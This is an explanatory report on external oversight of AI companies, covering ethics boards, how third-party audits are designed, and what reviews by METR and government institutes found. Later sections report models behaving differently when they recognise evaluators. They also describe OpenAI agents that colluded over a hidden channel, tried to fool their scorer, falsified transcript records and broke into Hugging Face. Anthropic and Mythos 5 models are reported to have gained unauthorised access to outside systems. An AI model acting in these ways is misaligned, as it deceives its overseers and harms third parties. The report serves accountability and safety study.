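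Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on a narrow set of decisions, namely whether particular posts stay on Facebook or Instagram, and its rulings are binding. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the board had 22 part-time members, reportedly with six-figure salaries, and an annual budget of $20 million. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. A committee of members sets the criteria for choosing cases.

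Meta's Oversight Board is the most elaborate attempt so far to protect an ethics board from the company that pays for it. Its members can make binding rulings on individual posts, but they cannot stop Meta from releasing an AI model. Meta gave up control over posts that matter very little to its business as a whole, even if they matter a great deal to the people who wrote them. A company would find it much harder to give outsiders a veto over its next model.

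Schuett and colleagues also suggest that a company could let an ethics board appoint one or more of its directors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a body with this kind of power, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees choose some of the directors who vote on the company's decisions, but do not advise on products. This gives outsiders more lasting influence than advice does, but the influence is indirect, because the trustees must rely on the directors' judgement after appointing them.

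### Are these boards decoration?

These companies are easy to accuse of ethics washing. Each could tell the public that it was listening to independent experts, but could also ignore any advice that threatened something it badly wanted, and usually did. Axon announced its drones over its board's objections. OpenAI kept working on erotica after a unanimous warning. DeepMind Health moved into Google months after its panel had asked for protection from its owners' wishes.

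There is decent evidence that external boards can influence companies, most of it from Axon's board. The members who resigned credited the board with keeping face recognition out of Axon's products, getting the company to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data, and persuading it to support laws on licence plate readers. They made these claims in a letter explaining why they had lost faith in Axon, so they had no reason to flatter it. They may still have overrated their own influence, as people tend to, and civil liberties campaigners were also pressing companies to stop selling face recognition to the police.

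The board may also have had successes that outsiders cannot see. Its members believed they had changed which products Axon developed, but their non-disclosure agreements barred them from discussing any product that never reached the market. The public would therefore never hear about a harmful product that the board had persuaded Axon to drop early, and could not distinguish that board from one that had achieved nothing. SAP's external advisory panel is similarly hard to judge, since a panel that never disagrees with its company in public could be persuading it in private or raising few objections.

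Resignation is the strongest signal that members of an advisory board can send, because they give up their positions and alert outsiders to a problem without revealing any secrets. At Axon, the resignations coincided with a halt to the drone project four days after the company announced it. The members could make their case openly because Axon had already made the plan public. Had Axon gone ahead quietly, the non-disclosure agreements might have made it harder for them to explain why they were leaving.

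But members can resign only once. Those who left Axon could no longer see what products it was planning, and the company could appoint a new council with a narrower job. When Axon started testing face recognition three and a half years later, Friedman had to criticise the work from outside, without access to the test results. Threatening to resign may therefore give members more influence than resigning, as long as the company believes the threat.

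Even a board that changes nothing can inform the public. Without DeepMind Health's panel, people outside the company would have known less about its contracts, its security and its unclear business model. The panel could inform them because it controlled its own reports, whereas the public learned of the OpenAI council's warning from a newspaper.

"Decoration" is therefore too harsh a word for the boards at Axon and DeepMind Health, which gave advice that their companies sometimes took and told the public things it would not otherwise have known. It is a reasonable description of Google's council, even if Google meant well. It is too early to judge OpenAI's council. The boards' records suggest that advisory boards do best with decisions that are still easy to change, and that a company's promise to listen to a board is weak evidence of what it will do when the advice becomes difficult to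 follow.

The table applies the five tests of independence to the bodies that review a company's products or decisions. It describes Axon's board as of 2019, DeepMind Health's panel as of 2018 and Meta's board as of 2023.

| Test | Google's ATEAC | Axon's AI ethics board | DeepMind Health's panel | OpenAI's expert council | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoints | Google | Axon at first; later members needed the board's approval | Panel's chair and a company representative nominated; DeepMind decided | OpenAI | A formation committee at first; later a committee of the board proposed members |
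| Pays | No terms in the announcement | Axon | DeepMind paid for experts and, from 2018, a fee to members | Unclear | Meta, through a trust funded years ahead |
| Sets the scope | Google | Largely the board, within AI and policing technology | Panel | OpenAI set the general remit | Board chose cases, but only about content on Meta's platforms |
| Controls access | Google; never put to use | Axon, which answered all requests | DeepMind; broad access, later reportedly in dispute | OpenAI | Meta, for anything not already public |
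| Decides on publication | Google planned a summary | Board, except on unreleased products | Panel, with notice to the company for anything outside the annual report | Unclear; the press revealed its warning | Board published rulings but not minutes |

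## How does a third-party AI audit work, and what can it establish?

A good third-party audit can establish that a particular system met stated criteria under stated conditions, but not that a company's AI is safe in general. Changes to the system can make the audit's findings misleading within weeks.

Auditors of frontier AI have no agreed procedure yet, but Brundage and colleagues propose one based on audits in other fields. For example, a developer might claim that its chatbot does not give medical advice that could seriously harm anyone, and hire an outside firm to audit the claim.

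### Terms, scope and criteria

The developer and the auditor first agree on a contract, which should cover what the auditor will examine, what it may see, how long it has and who decides what to publish. Companies usually negotiate these terms privately, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. These terms can compromise the auditor's independence before testing starts, as can the way the auditor is chosen and paid.

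An audit of medical advice also needs doctors, whom the audit firm may have to bring in as subcontractors. One lead auditor should take responsibility for the whole audit, because the organisations involved can otherwise miss problems that none of them is responsible for.

The next decision is what counts as "the chatbot". The developer may run a large model for paying customers, a cheaper one for everyone else and a special version for a hospital group. An auditor who tests only the first could report a true result that misleads people who use the other two. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", and describe three similar mistakes:

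- **Configuration drift.** The developer changes the chatbot's instructions, filters or search tool after the audit, so the same model behaves differently.
- **Unsafe combinations.** A model that refuses a dangerous request in one chat may still provide the same help in pieces, across several chats or through software that links many steps together.
- **Overlooked security.** The public product is well protected, but the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

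Because of these mistakes, they want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. That would be excessive for a narrow claim about medical advice, but the auditor should at least list every version of the chatbot that people can use and report which ones it tested.

The auditor then needs criteria, which it should write down before testing starts. With the doctors' help, it might decide that an answer fails if following it would probably put someone in hospital. No detailed criteria for frontier AI are generally accepted, so auditors have to draw on laws, international standards and the company's own policies. The company's policies may require very little. If detailed criteria are public, a developer can train its model to do well on them without making it much safer.

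### What the auditor may see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could show about the medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Enter questions and read the answers | Dangerous answers to questions the auditor thinks of asking |
| Gray-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely the chatbot was to give a dangerous answer that it happened not to give |
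| White-box | Inspect everything inside the model, and train it further | Dangerous behaviour that ordinary questions do not bring out |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, internal test results and records of how the company uses the model | Whether the developer knew about dangerous answers, and what it did about them |

Black-box testing misses some failures because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions and have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues report that it is unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

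An auditor who sees only a system's final answers also cannot see how its parts work together. If the developer has added a filter that blocks answers about drug doses, for example, the auditor cannot tell whether the model itself is safe or the filter is blocking its unsafe answers. If only the filter is stopping them, one unusual spelling of a drug's name could be enough to get a dangerous answer through.

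Deeper access helps with these problems. An auditor would have to ask a chatbot the same question about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a reply that it gives once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who can see the model's probabilities can calculate how likely that reply is without having to produce it. White-box auditors can also train the model a little further to find out whether its safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it.

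Black-box testing still has the advantage of showing how the actual system behaves, regardless of its internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* therefore treats it as the minimum for any informative audit. An auditor who studied a model's internals but never used the finished chatbot could miss a fault in the product that people rely on. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Ideally, an auditor would have both kinds of access, because each provides different information.

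Developers have a legitimate reason to limit auditors' access, because a leak could help competitors or criminals. Even a model's output probabilities can reveal details of its design. But an auditor can run white-box tests at the developer's offices, or through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, though so far only on small systems that no customers use. Auditors need to keep their tests secret too, because a developer that can see the tests can train its next model on them.

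Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that auditors also need information and time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, once had to rely on OpenAI to confirm that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. With the full internal results, METR could have checked this itself.

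The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with less than three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. During a longer audit, however, the developer may keep changing the model and then release something quite different from what the auditor tested.

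Readers of an audit report need a list of what the auditor could do, because a label like "gray-box" is too vague. Charnock and colleagues count some further training of the model as gray-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box.

### Testing and interviews

The auditor can check the developer's own work, try different methods, or do both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) separates these two purposes from a third, supplying expertise that a company's staff lack. For example, a company that hires doctors to write its medical tests gets outside help, but its claim has not been independently checked.

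Repeating the developer's tests can expose scoring mistakes or show that a small change in wording changes the result, but it will not reveal that the tests were badly chosen. A chatbot could answer every question in a medical exam correctly and still mishandle a frightened parent's vague description of a sick child. Doctors reading the exam might notice that it omits such cases, though they would not find a bug in the scoring software. The auditor should also write new questions and try to trick the chatbot into giving dangerous answers.

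Company documents need similar care because, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, they describe how a system is supposed to work, which may not be how it works under pressure. Interviews can help. For example, the auditor could ask the engineer on duty what happened the last time a user reported a dangerous answer, then compare the reply with the written policy and the incident log. Interviews are less useful if managers choose who is interviewed or sit in. If the company refuses to provide something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it.

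### From draft findings to expiry

The developer should see the draft findings before publication, because auditors can make mistakes, such as testing an old version of the system by accident. But this also lets the developer argue for gentler wording. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting the developer's comments to set points in the process and keeping a record of its objections and how the auditor dealt with them.

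The developer can also use this time to fix problems, which is good for users but can make the final report misleading. If the auditor found 40 dangerous answers and the developer corrected all of them, "no outstanding problems" would be true but leave out the most useful evidence about how carefully the company tests its products. The report should give the original result as well as the fix.

An audit's conclusion should go no further than its evidence. In one sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor states only that three weeks of testing through the developer's interface produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Many readers would remember this as "the auditors found it safe". An auditor can make this misreading less likely by stating the length of the audit and the limits on access next to the conclusion, as the sample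 does.

Publication usually involves a compromise. The company's board should receive the full report, while the public may get a summary that leaves out details such as a working method of bypassing the system's filter. The auditor should confirm that the summary is fair, since the developer could otherwise remove embarrassing findings along with dangerous ones.

Finally, the audit's conclusion needs an expiry date or a list of changes that would invalidate it. A new model, weaker filters or a new way of using the chatbot should prompt the auditor to look again. Developers adjust their systems too often for a full audit each time, and the industry has no agreed threshold for how big a change must be to call for another review. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents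 would prompt extra reviews, and software would monitor everyday changes.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the auditor picks 3,000 medical questions at random from those that people ask the chatbot, and the doctors find no dangerous answers. The auditor can then be 95% confident, in the usual statistical sense, that the rate of dangerous answers is no higher than 0.1%, though it may not be zero. If the chatbot gave a dangerous answer with probability *p*, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for *p* = 0.1% and smaller for any higher *p*.

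When no test fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, here 3/3,000.

If people ask the chatbot ten million medical questions a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 dangerous answers daily. The real number may be much lower, but these tests cannot rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to one dangerous answer a day, the auditor would need about 30 million tests without a dangerous answer, and doctors would have to read every response. Random testing alone therefore cannot show that a widely used system almost never fails.

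Even the 0.1% bound depends on the test questions being representative. If all 3,000 were in English, but 1% of real questions were in a language the chatbot handles badly and it answered 20% of those dangerously, the overall failure rate would be at least 0.2%, or 20,000 dangerous answers a day. The auditor could not discover this by asking more questions in English.

The tests must also be independent of each other. If the auditor wrote the 3,000 questions by rewording 30 basic ones a hundred times each, the audit may cover little more than 30 situations. In the worst case, the bound is then about 3/30, or 10%. Scoring mistakes also raise the bound. If the doctors notice only half of the dangerous answers, it doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

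When the developer changes the model, the bound no longer applies, because the 3,000 answers came from the old version. The new version could be safer or more dangerous, and the old results are useful only as far as there is good reason to think the two behave alike. The auditor can test again, but should use new questions in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones.

The way people use the chatbot can also change. If someone finds a trick that makes it give dangerous advice and posts it online, thousands of people may try a question that was missing from the original sample. Auditors therefore also need red-teaming, which can reveal a serious weakness that a random sample would almost certainly miss, although it doesn't give a failure rate.

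### Models that react to who is asking

The calculation also assumes that the chatbot treats the auditor like anyone else. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research lab Transluce in August 2026, that current models do not quite do this. They gave Anthropic's Claude models the kind of user information that its coding tool, Claude Code, can provide, such as a name, an email address and a job. They compared 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity.

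When the user was a well-known person in AI, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had just predicted. They also graded answers slightly more harshly, by 0.11 points out of 10. They refused borderline requests about as often as before.

The changes were larger for some people. When the user was presented as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then tested Askell's identity on 24 models from several companies, and 22 reported lower confidence than with an ordinary user. The difference was statistically significant for 16.

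An auditor would have had trouble noticing this by reading the models' written reasoning. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in less than 1% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%.

These findings weaken test results in general, because a test directly measures only how a model behaves towards the tester. Anthropic also warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. If the model recognises every test as a test, running more of them only gives the auditor a more precise measurement of how it behaves when tested.

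The effects that Zhong and colleagues found were mostly small and not obviously harmful, and none of their tasks measured dangerous medical advice. But an auditor who wants to show that failures happen less than 0.1% of the time cannot ignore a possible shift of one percentage point. Auditors would be sensible to test through accounts that look like those of ordinary users, and to repeat some tests under different identities to see whether the answers change.

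### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusion. The levels do not rate the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The costs and dates below are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasibility | Cost |
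|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks, mostly through its interface, with some documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them | Already tried | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months, with gray-box access and internal records | That the parts they sample are typical and the company is not deceiving them | Expected by mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
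| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything the company does, for years, with white-box access and constant monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; perhaps early 2027 with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus checks of the hardware and surprise inspections by several separate teams | Very little, mainly that nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Not feasible; perhaps late 2027 with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

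AAL-1 was the best existing practice when the paper was written. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples, but acknowledges that some standards in other fields would not consider work at this level an audit. An AAL-1 audit of the medical chatbot could find dangerous answers that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It could not show whether staff follow those policies when they are not being observed.

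An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, check that users get the same model the auditor tested, and compare past decisions with the written rules. This should catch carelessness and selective reporting, but a company determined to commit fraud could still succeed, for example by hiding a whole model from the auditor. AAL-3 auditors would look for hidden models by accounting for how the company uses its computers. AAL-4 borrows ideas from arms control verification and is meant for cases where even a rival government must be able to trust the result.

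Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Several of them work for organisations that test or audit AI and so could benefit if companies bought more audits. The most useful part of their proposal does not depend on these recommendations. It has auditors state what they took on trust, which lets sceptical readers decide whether an audit answers their particular doubt.

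### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

Companies may also point to certificates and reports that do not cover how their models behave. For example, according to ISO, the international body that publishes the standard, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation sets up, runs and continually improves its management of AI.

ISO 42001 certification takes two stages, after which the certifier makes periodic checks, according to DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*. ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* describes the stages in more detail. In the first, the certifier reviews how the company assesses risk and assigns responsibility. In the second, it tests how this works in practice, including whether the management system matches the AI that the company has deployed. The company must be certified again after three years. DQS and ERM CVS both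 sell certification, so their documents describe what they offer and are not evidence of how thorough certifiers are.

*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, explains that the certificate may cover only a single department. Even a new company that isn't fully operating may qualify if it can show that it has suitable policies and procedures. The developer of the medical chatbot could therefore hold a valid certificate for a department that has nothing to do with the chatbot. A certificate that covers the right team is evidence that someone is responsible for dangerous answers and has a process for dealing with them, but it doesn't indicate how often they happen.

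A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security. The company can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether systems process data completely and accurately. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

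For the chatbot, the accountant might check that only authorised staff can change the model or read users' medical questions. But the accountant would not normally ask doctors to judge the answers, so a chatbot with a clean SOC 2 report could still give bad medical advice. Companies also tend to share the full report only with customers and others who agree to keep it confidential.

### Making the limits readable

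Readers can take an audit's limits into account only if the report states them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary that could be a separate document or part of an existing report. It would cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Auditors would also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

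To see how much of this was already public, Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They scored each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 on access and resources. Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access, and none gave a thorough account.

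The score for how evaluators were chosen and paid was even lower, at 0.15, and only three reports included anything about it. Some of the others were developers' reports on their own models, where readers can guess who paid, but all seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which test other organisations' models, also scored zero. These evaluators may have had no conflicts of interest, but readers could not check this from the reports.

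An audit card would make such gaps obvious, but it would not make the audit any better. Staufer and colleagues scored only how fully the reports described the work, so a report that openly explained why nobody had reviewed its methods could get full marks for that topic. The auditor of the medical chatbot could fill in a perfect card for a week of poor tests, although a careful reader could then see that the tests were poor.

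Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, provide tools for the examination as well as a template for the report. They use "assurance" to mean a review that covers both how people built and run a system and its results, with the aim of improving the system while work on it continues. Their tools include a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage, and a set of interview questions for everyone from company leaders to the people the system affects. The reviewer then rates each stage against good practice. For the medical chatbot, this could show that the developer had tested the model well but had no good way to learn about harm after release, which a single overall verdict might hide.

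The researchers tried the method on a large company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report that the method worked in both settings and revealed problems specific to each system. This is early evidence, since they ran both trials themselves. They do not try to show that a better process leads to better results.

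Their definition of "third party" is also loose. It includes anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a reviewer from another department of the same company could qualify. A report that followed their template would still need to state who employs the reviewer.

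## What have outside reviews of AI companies found?

Outside reviewers have found errors, security flaws and overconfident arguments that AI companies had missed or had not made public, and the companies have fixed some of these problems. Early audits mostly checked narrow claims about fairness. The most detailed recent reviews come from METR, which in 2026 examined Anthropic's argument that its models are safe and investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

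### HireVue, pymetrics and Facebook

ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered only the ready-made assessments that employers used to screen people early in their careers. It did not cover HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces, which critics had objected to most. HireVue had already decided to drop face analysis, after a privacy group complained to US regulators and the company's own research suggested that faces added little to what applicants said. But in January 2021 HireVue announced the audit and the end of face analysis together, so a hurried reader could have thought that the audit had covered face analysis or ended it.

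Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University asked more precise questions in their audit of pymetrics, whose software scores job applicants on how they play a set of computer games. The company claimed to check each scoring model against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a hiring method looks suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If half of the men pass, for example, at least 40% of the women should too. Wilson and colleagues found that the code included this check and that it worked. But they did not examine whether people who are good at the games are also good at the job, so software that chose applicants at random could have passed the same audit.

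Facebook's civil rights audit was much broader, covering subjects such as advertising, voter suppression, hate speech and bias in AI. The company commissioned it in 2018 from Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, who worked with lawyers from the firm Relman Colfax. Their final report, in July 2020, credited Facebook with real progress but sharply criticised its decision to leave up posts by President Trump that made false claims about postal voting. The auditors also wanted checks for AI bias to be compulsory throughout the company instead of voluntary.

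Facebook had paid for the audit, but it published the criticism. It agreed to some of the recommendations, including a senior civil rights role that it filled in January 2021, but said it would not make every change the auditors wanted. It did not take down the posts about postal voting. The audit is good evidence that a paid reviewer can embarrass a client, but it gives less reason to think that embarrassment changes decisions the client's leaders care about.

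### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR reviews Anthropic's published reports on the risk that its models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example because of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. No one can measure this risk directly, so each report is a long argument, and METR examines whether the evidence supports it. This is harder than determining whether a hiring tool passes a statistical test.

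The first of these arguments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. It concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released it with one review by its own staff and another by METR. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

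The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument on misalignment as a series of claims, most of which fall into three groups:

- **Capabilities.** The models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm in secret.
- **Alignment.** Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
- **Safeguards.** If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent most of the harm. Anthropic is less confident of this for misalignment that is both hidden and widespread.

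The argument is stronger for having several parts, because the models could be safe even if one part failed. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk as of July 2026, but mainly because of the first group. In the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

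Agreement on these grounds may not last long, since each new generation of models is more capable. The grounds are also getting harder to check. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 did too well for METR to set an upper limit on its abilities from those tasks alone. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

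METR based its October review on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the three things that were supposed to keep the risk low, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since they could help someone evade the monitoring. But readers of the public report could not have known that the missing examples were unfavourable. METR disclosed this in its review without publishing the examples.

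The review was also fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the internal report alone and had no wider access to the company. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, it saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could redact any part of METR's October review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR reports that Anthropic's comments led to small changes but did not alter any conclusion.

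### Two other METR reviews, before and after

In one section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The survey also had too few respondents, and its questions were too coarse, to provide much evidence about risk.

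One miscounted answer matters more in a small survey than in a survey of thousands, and anyone without the responses would have had trouble spotting it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its original review next to an updated one so that readers could see its initial objections.

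In November METR reviewed the same subject again, with much better access. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, where Anthropic had planned to start treating automated research as a more serious concern.

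METR published this review alongside a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

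In October, METR saw little beyond one document and published everything it wrote. A month later, it saw far more but had to leave out most of its best evidence. Its second judgement was probably better informed, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust because they cannot examine the evidence themselves. METR warns that much of the redacted material could reasonably be read in more than one way.

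Anthropic had by then given six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the arrangement, adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. A company with the right to redact a report can still remove a great deal from it, as the November study shows.

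### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outside researchers have investigated an actual incident as well as the possible harms covered in risk reports. In July 2026, OpenAI had to explain an incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

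OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to exploit a particular software weakness to obtain a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. Some exercises were impossible because the weakness could not be used that way. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a system meant for installing software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

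The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together on ways to fool the scorer or tamper with the records. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

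Wijk and colleagues describe agents that were trying to deceive whatever was judging them, rather than to get the answer keys, so locking the keys away might not be enough to prevent another incident. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran, though always on a small scale. An investigator who trusted the transcripts completely would have been misled in places.

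The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they sent the company a report that raised questions about its data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. After a second report noted that the data was incomplete, they returned for another two days and received more complete data. The extra visits also let them correct at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

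The three reviewers ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. That was far too much for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no fee, as is its usual policy, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report.

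OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The review did not cover the earlier incidents during training, a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Wijk and colleagues could therefore explain in great detail what the agents did, but not how training had produced agents that would do it, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

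METR wants future inquiries to cover those questions. According to The Decoder, METR has called for root cause analysis, which would try to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's countermeasures address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

### An incident that Anthropic's own search missed

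On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

That search missed a group of transcripts. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it found them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and this review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

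Anthropic found the fourth incident before METR began its review, because it had to assemble a complete set of records for an outsider. The incident might have come to light anyway, but the company had already searched once, for a public disclosure, and missed it. This benefit of outside review is easy to overlook because it never appears among a reviewer's findings.

Anthropic made changes while METR's outside review was still being planned, so they cannot count as results of that review. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes new measures from the previous month, which followed the incidents. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task.

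### Tests by government institutes

Government testing has produced the clearest cases of a company fixing something because an outsider found it. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another trick could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early, but found the flaws by attacking the version already on sale.

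The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. It sent some of these reports before the products were released. OpenAI changed the safeguards' setup in response to some reports and used others to train the filters that detect dangerous requests.

Such findings are easier to act on than METR's. An engineer who receives a working attack can reproduce it, fix the weakness and run the attack again. The company also has good reason to fix the problem. An argument that is "far from adequate" has no comparable fix, and remedying it might require months of research or delaying a model.

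In 2026 AISI found a problem that was harder to patch when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the model's usual security safeguards were switched off. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations. AISI published this on 4 August. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analysed the nine transcripts, and a separate independent report came out the same day.

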